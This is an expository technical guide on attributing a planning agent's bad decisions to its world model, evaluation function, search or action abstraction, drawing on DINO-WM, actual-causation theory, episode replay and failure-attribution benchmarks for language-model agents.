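# How to Find Which Component of a Planning Agent Caused a Bad Decision

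## The components of a planning agent and what it means to blame one

A planning agent is an AI system that uses a model of its surroundings to predict the outcomes of many action sequences, scores each outcome, and carries out the sequence with the best score. Chess programs and many experimental robots work this way. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the robot version, based on a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. One part predicts the future under each candidate plan, another rates the predictions, and a planner executes only the first step of the best-rated plan before planning again.

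When a planning agent makes a bad decision, the fault can lie in any of four components. The world model predicts what follows from an action in a given state. The evaluation function scores how good a predicted outcome is. The search decides which action sequences to try and which one to choose. The action abstraction, which the designer fixes before the search starts, determines which actions the search can consider and how coarse they are. Each component needs a different repair. The world model needs better training data, the evaluation function needs a different score, the search needs more or smarter sampling, and the action abstraction needs a richer set of actions. If the evaluation function ranks bad outcomes first, a larger search probably won't fix the decision.

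### One decision, step by step

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent simple enough to follow through a whole decision. The agent plans from images. In one of its tasks, Push-T, a small pusher on a simulated tabletop has to push a T-shaped block into a goal pose (a position and an angle) and finish at a goal position of its own. The agent receives the goal as an image of the desired end state.

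The agent's world model is a neural network with about 19 million parameters, which the team trained on 18,500 recorded Push-T trajectories. A separate network with fixed weights, the image encoder DINOv2, turns each image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, with 384 numbers, called features, per patch. The world model predicts how these features will change, not the images themselves. One prediction step covers five elementary actions, each a small displacement of the pusher in two dimensions.

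The search is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples plans at random and gradually narrows in on the better ones. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists the settings of the released code. With those settings, a decision runs as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into features.
2. CEM draws 300 plans from a bell curve. A plan consists of 25 elementary actions with two coordinates each, so it is a list of 50 numbers.
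3. For every plan, the world model predicts the features after the first five actions, then uses that prediction to compute the next one, until it reaches the end of the plan.
4. The evaluation function computes the squared distance between the final predicted features and the goal features. This is the plan's cost, and lower is better.
5. CEM keeps the 30 cheapest plans, refits the bell curve to their mean and spread, and draws 300 new plans from it.
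6. After 30 rounds and 9,000 scored plans, the agent executes the result, takes a new image and plans again, up to three times per task.

The last step affects what an auditor should record. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits a closely related release of the same agent, which keeps 10 plans per round instead of 30 and executes the mean of the final bell curve. That mean is an average of good plans and may not match any candidate, meaning any plan the search tried and scored. An auditor who wants to know what the agent did should therefore save the executed plan as well as the best-scoring candidate.

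Zhou and colleagues tested the agent on 50 sampled Push-T tasks. It solved 90%, or 86% when it executed its plan without replanning. They then kept the world model and cost the same but replaced CEM with gradient descent, which adjusts a single plan by following the slope of the cost. Success without replanning dropped from 86% to 28%. In another experiment, they kept the search the same but trained the world model on 200 trajectories instead of 18,500, and success dropped from 92% to 8%. A success rate measures the whole agent, so it can be low even when the world model or the search is good.

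### Where one component ends and the next begins

Action abstraction and search are the easiest components to confuse, since both can explain why the agent never considered the right plan. The action abstraction is at fault if the design ruled out the plan before the search started, and the search is at fault if it dropped the plan or never reached it.

In DINO-WM, the action abstraction includes the two-dimensional displacements and the plan length of 25 actions. If the block needs 40 actions to reach its goal, no plan can contain the solution, however long CEM samples. The design does permit a long, steady push in one direction, but CEM rarely samples one because it draws the five actions in each group independently, so they tend to cancel out. Yin and colleagues calculate that in the first round, a group's average along one coordinate has only about a 4.7% chance of being as far from zero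 as is typical of the training data. The absence of such a push therefore counts as a fault of the search.

In a harder case, Yin and colleagues changed the planner to choose one action per block and hold it for all five steps, which leaves 10 numbers to choose instead of 50. Across 1,188 episodes with three world models, failures fell from 135 to 61. They count the whole difference as search error, which they define as any failure that another planner with the same model, cost function and budget would avoid. By the rule above, holding the action changes the action abstraction, since the designer makes that choice before the search begins. The original failures still belong to the search wherever a held plan would have worked, because the released planner could have held an action and almost never did. A fault in one component can therefore be easiest to repair by changing another. However,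 if a task requires the pusher to turn within a five-action block, the new planner can't find the plan with any amount of sampling, and the action abstraction is at fault.

The encoder is also hard to separate from the other components, because the world model predicts in its features and the evaluation function measures distance in them. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the grid of patches with a single summary vector per image, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. The change affected both the world model's input and the evaluation function's distance measure, so the drop doesn't show which of the two was responsible. A workable convention is to count the encoder as part of the evaluation function whenever the auditor scores real outcomes, because those scores depend on the encoder but not on the world model's predictor.

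Some agents have no border between prediction and score. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) says that in the joint-embedding world models deployed so far, which predict features rather than images (DINO-WM is one example), people write the cost by hand after training. It proposes a model whose training objective is also its planning cost. Scoring a candidate takes one pass through the network per noise draw and needs no separate distance. For such an agent, there may be no answer to whether the prediction or the score caused a bad decision, and an auditor would have to treat the two as one component.

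### Three meanings of blame

"The world model caused the failure" can mean quite different things, and people can easily switch between these meanings mid-argument without noticing.

Blaming a component may mean saying that it departs from its specification. For example, the predictor's error exceeds the tolerance, or the search returns a plan that it scored worse than another it had considered. An engineer can check this on a test bench without examining the failure, so the check gives little evidence about what caused the failure. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing accidents among robots and software agents, borrows the structure of negligence law and separates breach of duty from causation. A verdict can then state that a party breached its duty but that the breach did not affect the outcome. A component can also meet its specification and still cause failures. In DINO-WM,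 CEM ran exactly as its code specifies, yet changing how it samples removed more than half of the agent's failures.

Blaming a component may mean that replacing it would have turned the bad decision into a good one. The auditor then has to specify the replacement, since a perfect simulator and a slightly better network can give different answers. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the random draws of the search, because otherwise the improvement could come from a lucky sample. *IMWM* (2026) reports a replacement of this kind over whole sets of tasks, using the real simulator instead of the learned predictor while keeping the encoder, cost function, CEM budget and replanning schedule the same. Success barely improved, and on one task it fell. The learned predictor must have made some errors, as all learned predictors do, but removing them helped very little.

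Blaming a component may also mean that it accounts for most of the loss over many decisions. A team wants to know this when it decides what to work on for the next six months. The fall from 135 failures to 61 is evidence of this kind, and as Yin and colleagues note, it requires no diagnosis of individual episodes. For the same reason, it can't show which component caused a particular failure. Even if the search accounts for most of an agent's failures, the one under audit may have come from the score.

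The replacement meaning of blame matters most when auditing one bad decision, but it becomes hard to apply when there are two or more faults.

### When two faults each suffice

The usual test of causation is the "but for" test from law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. For example, an agent might have a faulty world model and a faulty search, and an auditor might be able to repair either one. The costs below are invented, and lower is better.

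In case 1, the agent picks a bad plan with a cost of 0.50, which the world model predicts correctly. A good plan exists with a true cost of 0.10, but the search never samples it, and the world model would wrongly predict a cost of 0.70 for it. In case 2, the world model predicts a cost of 0.30 for a bad plan whose true cost is 0.90. The candidates include an adequate plan with a cost of 0.40 but not a good plan with a cost of 0.10. The world model predicts both of the latter costs correctly.

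| | Nothing repaired | World model repaired | Search repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | bad plan | bad plan (good one still unsampled) | bad plan (0.50 beats 0.70) | good plan |
| Case 2 | bad plan | adequate plan (0.40 beats 0.90) | good plan (0.10 beats 0.30) | good plan |

In case 2, repairing either fault corrects the decision, so both faults pass the but-for test and both are causes. In case 1, repairing only one fault doesn't help, so neither passes the test. An auditor who swaps components one at a time would have to conclude that nothing caused the failure.

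Philosophers and computer scientists have worked for decades on this problem, which they call actual cause, meaning the cause of one particular event rather than of a general tendency. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) proposed that an effect may depend on its cause only under certain contingencies. On this account, both faults in case 1 are causes, because the bad decision would depend on the search if the world model were sound, and on the world model if the search were sound.

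Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later tightened the rule. In his version, a set of facts is an actual cause if (1) the facts and the outcome both occurred, (2) changing those facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other facts held at their actual values, and (3) no smaller set meets the first two conditions. The analyst can no longer hold those other facts at invented values, such as a sound search. Halpern's example is a forest fire with lightning and a dropped match, either of which would have burned the forest down. The modified definition treats the pair as the cause and each one as part of it, while the older definitions call each a cause. Case 1 has the same structure, and "these two faults together" seems the more useful verdict there because it shows that both need repair.

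A degree of responsibility expresses the same information as a number. Du and Chen add the number of facts in the cause to the number of facts held frozen, then divide 1 by the sum. Each party gets the highest value it reaches. The two faults in case 1 get 1/2 each, and the two in case 2 get 1 each. These degrees need not add up to 1. Shares that add up to the total at stake require another method, such as the Shapley value, which Mu and Najib (2026) use in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*.

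Case 1 also shows that a failure's label may not name its only cause. Jia and colleagues call it a search failure when the search never tried a known solution that the agent itself scores above the candidates it did try. They call it a scoring failure when a bad candidate scores at least as high as the known solution. Case 1 would count as a scoring failure, although the search also missed the good plan. Jia and colleagues say that their labels are not exclusive causes.

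Preemption, where one cause acts first and stops another from operating, is a second pattern that defeats the but-for test. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) pairs it with overdetermination, where two causes each suffice. In Halpern's standard example of preemption, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but without her throw Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Her throw is clearly the cause, even though the bottle would have broken without it. The modified definition identifies her throw as the cause by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If Suzy's throw is then removed, the bottle survives.

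Planning agents are prone to preemption because their components act in a fixed order. Suppose the action abstraction excludes the right plan, and the search budget is so small that CEM would have missed that plan anyway. The exclusion has Suzy's role. Because the right plan was never available to the search, CEM did not actually miss it. With that fact held fixed, the failure depends on the action abstraction alone. This agrees with the boundary rule, under which an exclusion made before the search starts belongs to the action abstraction. Widening the set of actions still would not have saved the decision, because the search would then have missed the right plan due to its small budget.

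The verdict also depends on which facts the auditor records. If the only variables are "actions too narrow", "budget too small" and "bad decision", the two faults look just like the lightning and the match, and the asymmetry between them disappears. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a model, and that people can argue about which model is better. In practice, this means choosing the variables before looking for the component to blame.

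### The error bound for lookahead, and its limits

There is a theorem that seems to offer a shortcut, because it splits an agent's loss into one term per component. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, proved it for agents that look H steps ahead. Their agent collects a reward at every step, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its size, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the sequence with the highest sum of H predicted rewards plus γ^H times a learned value, an estimate of everything that comes afterwards. Its long-run return, J_agent, falls short of the best possible return, J_best, by at most this much:

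J_best − J_agent ≤ 2/(1 − γ^H) × [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H × ε_v ]

C = ε_m × R_max × (γ + 2γ² + … + (H−1)γ^(H−1)) + γ^H × H × ε_m × V_max

- ε_m is the world model's error: the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the true and the predicted probabilities of what comes next (in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1).
- ε_p is the search's error: how far the plan it finds falls short of the best H-step plan.
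- ε_v is the evaluation function's error: the largest gap, over all states, between the learned value and the true optimal value.
- R_max and V_max are the highest possible reward per step and the highest learned value.

C adds up the effect of prediction errors. Each γ^t is multiplied by t because these errors accumulate, so after t steps the predicted state can be off by up to t times ε_m. The value error is multiplied by γ^H because it affects only what lies beyond the horizon.

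If γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and V_max = 10, the highest possible return is 10. The errors in this example are ε_m = 0.01, ε_p = 0.1 and ε_v = 1.

| | H = 5 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Factor 2/(1 − γ^H) | 4.88 | 3.07 |
| World model's term, after the factor | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Search's term, after the factor | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Value's term, after the factor | 2.88 | 1.07 |
| Bound on the loss | 4.93 | 3.02 |

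C grows with H, but the factor in front of it shrinks, and when V_max equals R_max/(1 − γ), as it does here, the two effects cancel exactly. With V_max = 2, the world model's term grows from 0.65 to 0.94. The table also keeps ε_p fixed, which favors the longer horizon because longer plans are usually harder to search. Sikchi and colleagues conclude from the bound that lookahead helps when the value function's errors outweigh the world model's.

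The column for H = 5 does not show that the value function deserves 59% of the blame for a bad decision, even in an agent that fits the theorem. (DINO-WM does not quite fit, because its distance to the goal is not an estimate of future reward.) The bound has no term for the action abstraction. It compares the agent with the best policy that uses the same actions, so it leaves out any loss from actions the designer did not include. The errors are maxima over all states, and the state in which the agent made its bad decision may have had none of them. The proof also assumes that the agent carries out all H steps before it plans again, and the bound applies to long-run return, not to the loss from one choice.

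A more serious problem is that the inequality only limits how bad a decision could be. Suppose the learned value is too high by 1 in every state. Then ε_v = 1, and the value function contributes 2.88 to the bound, by far the largest entry. But every candidate's score rises by the same amount, so their order stays the same and the agent chooses as it would with a perfect value function. Jia and colleagues observe that a prediction error common to all candidates also changes no choice. Whether the agent chooses the wrong plan depends on how the errors differ between that plan and the one it should have chosen, and a bound built from maximum errors contains no information about that difference.

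## Replaying a failed episode to find the decision that mattered

To compare the plan an agent chose with the one it should have chosen, an auditor has to put the agent back in the situation where it made the choice. This is often possible in a simulator, where the auditor can then rerun the episode with one thing changed. Replays can show which decision in a failed episode mattered, and whether it was bad or just unlucky. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from agents built on language models, which reason in text, call software tools and usually have no separate search or world model.

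### What to log

For each decision, the log should contain:

- the goal and the start state, which in a simulator means its full internal state and not just the camera image
- the random seeds, and how far the program had advanced through each stream of random numbers
- the version of every component, including the encoder, the cost function, the search settings and the permitted actions
- every candidate, with its predicted outcome and its score
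- the plan that the agent executed, and what happened next

Replaying an agent that uses outside services also requires a record of their responses. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), a design for auditing groups of software agents, stores every tool response in a "determinism capsule", along with the seeds, sampling settings and model versions. A replay can then read the recorded responses instead of calling the services again, so it doesn't, for example, issue the same refund twice.

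The candidate plans take up little storage. The DINO-WM agent scores 9,000 plans of 50 numbers each per decision, which take about 1.8 megabytes at four bytes per number. Each predicted outcome has 75,264 numbers, so the final outcomes of all 9,000 plans need about 2.7 gigabytes. An auditor who has the exact world model can recompute these outcomes from the plans. A reasonable compromise is to save all the plans and scores but only a sample of the predicted outcomes, which the auditor can use to check the recomputed ones.

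### Exact and resampled replay

In an exact replay, the auditor restores the saved state, runs the same code with the same random numbers and gets the same events, bit for bit. A saved state and a seed may not be enough for this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested replay on 24 states from a benchmark for software agents in which tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the language model. They restored identical snapshots into processes with the same seed as the live run. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

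The snapshots didn't record how far the live run had advanced through its random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position, every difference disappeared. An auditor would have missed the problem by looking only at the final grade, which was the same in all cases, or by comparing the copies only with each other. To catch it, an auditor has to check that the replay matches the original run.

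The same thing can easily happen with a planning agent. In DINO-WM, CEM uses 15,000 random numbers per round, or 450,000 per decision. If an auditor restores the state from just before the agent's second decision but restarts the random stream, CEM will sample different plans than it did in the episode and may choose a different plan.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed agents, guards against this by re-executing every recorded action up to the step in question and changing something only after every observation has matched the record byte for byte. Du and Chen add that replays of a language model should run one at a time on an otherwise idle server. A server that handles several requests together may add numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits of the result. A difference that small could change which plans CEM keeps when two nearly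 tie.

An auditor often cannot exactly replay a language model that runs on another company's servers, and nobody can restore a physical robot's surroundings exactly. The robot's decision is still a computation on a recorded image, so the auditor can replay that part exactly even if the consequences vary. Where exact replay is impossible, the auditor can repeat the replay many times and report how often each outcome occurs, with an interval. Du and Chen also report how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones. Sardianos and colleagues would count an effect only if the lower end of its 95% interval exceeds a threshold that the auditor has declared.

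These intervals are wide when there are few replays. If an agent fails in all 5 replays, the usual exact 95% interval for its true success rate still extends to 52%. After 50 failures in 50 replays, the upper limit is about 7%.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

A plan's outcome depends partly on chance. To tell a bad decision from bad luck, the auditor compares expected results, the average outcomes over many continuations from the same state. One set of continuations begins with the agent's chosen action, and the other begins with a reference action that the auditor has reason to think is better.

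Canale and Soulis use this comparison to score diagnoses. A language model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continues on its own, k times after the replacement and k times after its own original action:

causal repair = (successes after the replacement) / k − (successes after the original action) / k

They set k to 5. The second term works like the placebo group in a drug trial, because an agent may succeed on a second try without help. Of 78 failures that had recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts, they excluded 16 from the benchmark because the agent recovered in more than 20% of the replays of its own action. Without this check, an auditor could have credited almost any replacement action with rescuing those runs. Five replays per action are enough to estimate an average over many failures, but they leave the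 wide interval described above when judging a single failure.

The invented results below show how the comparison works for a planning agent that has failed once.

| Successes with the chosen plan | Successes with the reference plan | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 82 of 100 | 85 of 100 | bad luck |
| 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 | bad decision |
| 10 of 100 | 12 of 100 | probably lost already, so look at earlier decisions |

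These continuations need fresh random events. If the auditor keeps the random events of the original episode, the comparison only shows whether the reference would have saved that particular episode. Suppose the agent chose a plan that works 90% of the time, but the block happened to slip. Even if a plan that works 60% of the time would have saved that episode, the agent was right to choose the first one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp similarly distinguish claims about one particular course of events, which require exact replay, from claims about averages, which require repeated runs and evidence that the restored runs are statistically equivalent to live ones.

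A planning agent can also choose badly because its search happened to sample poor plans. To check for this, the auditor can repeat the decision from the same start state with new search seeds. If the agent picks the bad plan in 3 of 100 repeats, the original sample was unusual, but if it picks the bad plan in 95, the cause is systematic. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related test for language-model agents, which resamples one step under the agent's own policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The test needs no reference action, but so far it has been validated only on synthetic examples.

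### Where reference actions come from

For a planning agent, the most direct source is a recorded demonstration. Jia and colleagues use short windows of demonstrations or, in one simple navigation task, a script. They can diagnose only tasks that have a known solution. Their labels also depend on that solution, so a different demonstration could lead to a different verdict.

Experts can supply references for tasks without demonstrations, but the work is slow. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled the decisive mistake in 184 failed runs of language-model agents. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined every step of 289 runs and wrote down the ideal action wherever they saw a mistake. That took about 346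 hours, or 72 minutes per run.

A language model can propose the corrections instead of an expert. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show a model the failed run, the error messages and the correct solution. The model suggests a small correction to the first step, and they rerun the episode. If the run still fails, the model suggests a correction to the next step, and so on until a run succeeds. This saves expert time but may take as many reruns as the episode has steps.

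Including the correct answer in the prompt is also a problem, because the proposed action may depend on information that the agent never had. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CausalFlow*, a system for repairing failed runs. When they removed the correct answer from the prompt, the share of failures they could repair fell by 21 percentage points on a set of hard web-search questions and by 6 points on medical web searches, but rose by 6 points on programming tasks. A correction that depends on the answer may identify a step where the run could have gone differently, but it's weak evidence that the agent decided badly.

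Researchers can also start with a successful run and insert an error. The original action then serves as the reference without extra work, though inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

### Counterfactual debugging

Testing every decision separately is slow when an episode has thousands of steps. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method for one kind of failure. An agent follows a fixed policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that it learned in a world model. It earns a high return (total reward) in the model but a lower one in the real environment. The goal is to find the time steps at which differences between the model and the real environment caused the drop in return.

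1. Record an episode in the real environment and compare its return with the expected return in the world model. The difference is the gap to explain.
2. Give every time step a switch with two positions, "real" and "modelled", which determines where the next state and reward come from.
3. Rerun the episode with different combinations of switches. While a rerun stays on the recorded path, reuse the recorded events. Once it leaves the path, let the policy choose new actions and draw new events.
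4. Credit each step with the average change in return when its switch flips, over combinations of the other switches. (This average is a Shapley value, and the credits add up to the effect of flipping all switches.)
5. Because an episode of T steps has 2^T combinations, start with one switch for each half of the episode. Discard any block whose credit per step is close to zero, split the others in half and repeat until only single steps remain.

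Suppose an episode has eight steps, and the real environment lowers the agent's score by 2 points at step 3 and 4 points at step 6. In the first round, steps 1–4 get a credit of 2 and steps 5–8 a credit of 4. In the second round, steps 3–4 get 2, steps 5–6 get 4, and the other two blocks get 0 and are dropped. The third round splits the remaining blocks into four single steps, and only steps 3 and 6 get credit. The three rounds need 4, 16 and 16 combinations, or 36 in total, compared with 256 for testing every combination of eight switches. The difference grows quickly with the length of the episode.

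The averaging also helps with faults that only matter together. If the agent regains 6 points only when two steps both switch to the model, switching either one alone changes nothing, but the averaging credits each step with 3 points.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the Atari game Pong. Their agent scored 21, the maximum, in the normal game. In the version that represented the real world, the screen went black at some time steps, and the score fell to 15. The paper reports 15 blacked-out steps in its main text and ten in its appendix, but in both places it attributes the loss to only two, steps 536 and 1311. The blackout at step 536 did not lead to lost points until about step 600, so an auditor who examined only the moment when the score dropped would have missed the cause.

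They compared their method with the same credit calculation without splitting, and with SHAP and LIME, two general tools for explaining a model's predictions. They measured how much of the gap closed after removing the blackouts each method ranked highest. They allowed up to 5,000 reruns and averaged the results over ten runs of each method.

| Pong episode length (steps) | 100 | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
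|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With splitting: gap explained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| With splitting: reruns needed | 28 | 34 | 132 | 148 | 156 |
| Without splitting: gap explained | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Without splitting: reruns needed | 750 | 4,200 | – | – | – |
| SHAP: gap explained | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME: gap explained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. Li and colleagues used its ranking to decide how many blackouts mattered in each Pong episode, then gave that number to the other methods. SHAP and LIME also used reruns that each had new random events, so they could not explain the recorded episode. A test in a small grid world is cleaner because the experimenters subtracted a penalty at one, two or five steps and knew the right answer beforehand. The method found all of these steps, even in episodes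 of up to a million steps.

The method relies on there being few causes, since the number of combinations doubles with each additional step that matters. It also relies on the causes not canceling out. If one error loses 3 points and another in the same block gains 3, the block's credit is zero and the method discards both. Li and colleagues suggest a second run that uses the absolute size of the changes, but that run would also miss an exact cancellation, because flipping the whole block would still change nothing. They argue that cancellation is rare because a world model's errors usually add up over an episode.

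The experiments so far have not tested the method on a learned world model. They all used the unaltered simulator as the world model and an altered copy as reality, and the agents followed fixed policies instead of planning. For an agent like DINO-WM, which makes at most three plans per task, an auditor could assign one switch to each stretch between plans and test every combination (at most eight) without any splitting.

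### Naming the step in language-model agents

Research on language-model agents has mostly addressed a simpler problem, which is identifying the step in a failed run's log that was the decisive mistake. The starting point is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built from 184 labeled failures. The runs come from 127 teams of agents, in which each member has a role such as browsing the web or writing code. A mistake counts as decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes meet this definition, the benchmark uses the earliest as the correct answer.

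Zhang and colleagues had language models look for the mistake by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. Newer models do better with the same prompts. *DeFA* (2026) reports 22.3% to 27.2% accuracy for the step-at-a-time method, and about 60% when an answer within three steps counts as correct.

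Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, got further by separating steps that introduce an error from those that pass it on. A language model writes down how the task should go before it sees the intermediate steps, then uses this to mark suspicious steps. It labels how these steps depend on each other and drops those whose errors never reached the final answer. For the three strongest candidates, it judges whether the step introduced the error and whether correcting it would have been enough. Finally, it compares its choice with the neighboring steps.

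FALAT's best step accuracy was 46.0% on runs by automatically generated teams and 29.1% on runs by a hand-built team. The best earlier method that Rafi and colleagues ran with the same language models reached 37.3% and 17.0%. The automatically generated runs have at most ten steps, so a random guess would be right at least 10% of the time. On the hand-built team's longer runs, FALAT came within five steps of the labeled step about half the time. That may be enough to help a person decide where to start reading, but not to establish the cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that step accuracy remains well below agent accuracy across all the methods it compares.

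FALAT doesn't run its corrections. A language model only judges whether they would work. CausalFlow is closer to a real replay. For each step, Bonagiri and colleagues have a language model write three replacements and continue the run from each one. The step scores 1 if at least one replacement leads to success and 0 otherwise. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) this way, with rates from 21.9% on hard web-search questions to 52.4% on school arithmetic.

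That figure needs some caution because Bonagiri and colleagues executed the repaired programs only in the programming tasks. In the two web-search benchmarks, a language model predicted whether the repair would succeed. They checked 30 repairs by hand in each of those two benchmarks and found that about one in ten was wrong. The score also lacks a control for reruns that would succeed without the repair. If an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns from some step regardless of the replacement, at least one of three independent reruns would succeed 49% of the time, giving a score of 1 to a step that didn't cause the failure.

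### The dispute over single right answers

In and colleagues dispute that each failure has one decisive step. In their example, an agent writes code where it could have searched the web. One analyst expects a web search first and calls the step a mistake, while another considers the code a reasonable start and blames a later step. Their three experts often disagreed too. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a mistake, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The researchers conclude that language models are better at finding the mistaken step than Who&When suggests, because the benchmark counts reasonable answers as wrong.

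Zhang and colleagues had seen some of this disagreement. Their experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed, but agreeing on one label doesn't guarantee that only one correction would have worked.

However, when experts disagree, some of them may be wrong. In and colleagues did not rerun the failed runs with the experts' ideal actions, so a step with one vote could be a valid alternative, an error by that expert, or a real mistake that the other two overlooked. A replay could distinguish between these cases. Canale and Soulis therefore drop the labels and give credit for any correction that makes the agent succeed more often than the placebo does. Several answers can be right, but each has to pass this test. The best of 13 language models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points, and for 5 of the 62 failures, no model produced a successful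 repair.

A failure can have more than one acceptable answer even when it was made by inserting a known error. *ReCast* (2026) describes the successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, as a set of 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The inserted error is certainly a cause, but *DeFA* notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers. A later step in a long run may offer another chance to recover.

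An auditor's finding that a step was decisive is incomplete without the reference action and the replay results. Two auditors who use different reference actions can name different steps without contradicting each other.

### From a step to a component

These methods also trace a failure only to a step or a sub-agent. The labels in Who&When identify the responsible agent in a team, such as the one that browses the web, but don't separate its predictions from its judgments or its choice of action. Counterfactual debugging assumes that the failure comes from a difference between the world model and reality. If a planning agent's search misses the good plan in the model as well, the agent does equally badly in both, and there is no difference in performance to explain.

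Suppose replays show that the second of a planning agent's three plans caused it to fail an episode. The permitted actions may have ruled out the good plan, or the search may never have sampled it. Or the search may have sampled it and rejected it, because the world model predicted the wrong outcome or because the evaluation function scored a correctly predicted outcome too low. All four faults produce the same bad decision, so the auditor has to look at the candidates logged for that decision to tell them apart.

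## Checking the search tree by hand and by rule

An agent that plans against an opponent usually logs its candidates as a search tree. The tree starts from the current state and branches for every action the agent considers and every reply it expects, with a predicted state after each pair. If people can read these states, they can check the tree for predictions that can't be true.

### The Tug of War agent

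In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this with an agent that plays Tug of War, a two-player strategy game they built on the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player chooses a lane and buys buildings there that produce soldiers in every later wave. The soldiers (marines, immortals and banelings) march and fight on their own. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses.

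The agent describes each state as a list of readable numbers, such as the health of each base, the buildings each player owns, and the soldiers of each type in each part of a lane.

1. The action ranker, a neural network, scores the purchases the agent can afford (sometimes tens of thousands) and keeps the best 20. It also keeps the opponent's 10 best replies.
2. The transition model, which is the agent's world model, predicts the state 30 seconds later for each of the 200 pairs.
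3. From each predicted state, the agent looks one wave further ahead with 5 purchases and 3 replies, which gives 3,000 final states.
4. The value function estimates the agent's chance of winning from each final state.
5. A minimax rule passes these values back to the start. It assumes that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the agent, and it chooses the purchase with the best worst case.

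The ranker is part of the search because it decides which permitted actions enter the tree. But it uses the same network as the value function, so an error in that network can both keep a good purchase out of the tree and give a final state the wrong value.

### Reading trees by hand

Three of the system's developers and two of the agent's designers spent about four hours looking for flaws in 13 games the agent had lost. They learned little from early decisions, where almost every action had the same estimated chance of winning. They then concentrated on decisions just before the estimate dropped suddenly, and on those where the estimates differed visibly between actions.

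A sudden drop in the estimated value is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't prove that the agent has just made a mistake. The estimate comes from the value function, which may be wrong. If its estimates were too high for several waves, the drop may come long after the decision that lost the game.

The group found these flaws, among others:

| In the tree | Why it is wrong | Component |
|---|---|---|
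| A badly damaged base has more health one wave later | Bases never regain health | World model |
| The opponent has two immortals but no building that produces them | Only buildings produce soldiers | World model |
| Both players buy only in the top lane, but two such branches differ in the bottom lane | Purchases in one lane don't affect the other | World model |
| A base has about zero health, but play continues and the agent still has a chance of winning | The game is already lost | Evaluation function or search |
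| Two nearly identical final states predict wins in different lanes | Similar states should have similar values | Evaluation function |

Lam and colleagues list the continued game as an evaluation error, but add that it could also be a flaw in how the agent builds the tree. If the code had treated a health of almost zero as zero, the branch would have ended there. The world model could also be at fault, since it predicted a health slightly off zero. So even an obviously impossible branch may not show which component is faulty.

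The group also wrote a script to look for rising base health in every tree from six lost games. It found the error in four of the games, at the decision just before the loss. But the group didn't run the script on any games the agent won, so this result can't show that the error is more common when the agent loses.

These five people had built the system, and others find such flaws much harder to spot. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. The participants saw part of the same agent's tree at two decisions, with five world-model errors and five evaluation errors. Those who followed a structured review, answering set questions about what the agent did and why, found 23% of the errors on average, compared with 8% for those without the review. Khanna and colleagues had exaggerated some of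 the errors because pilot participants rarely noticed the natural ones, so these rates may be too high for real audits.

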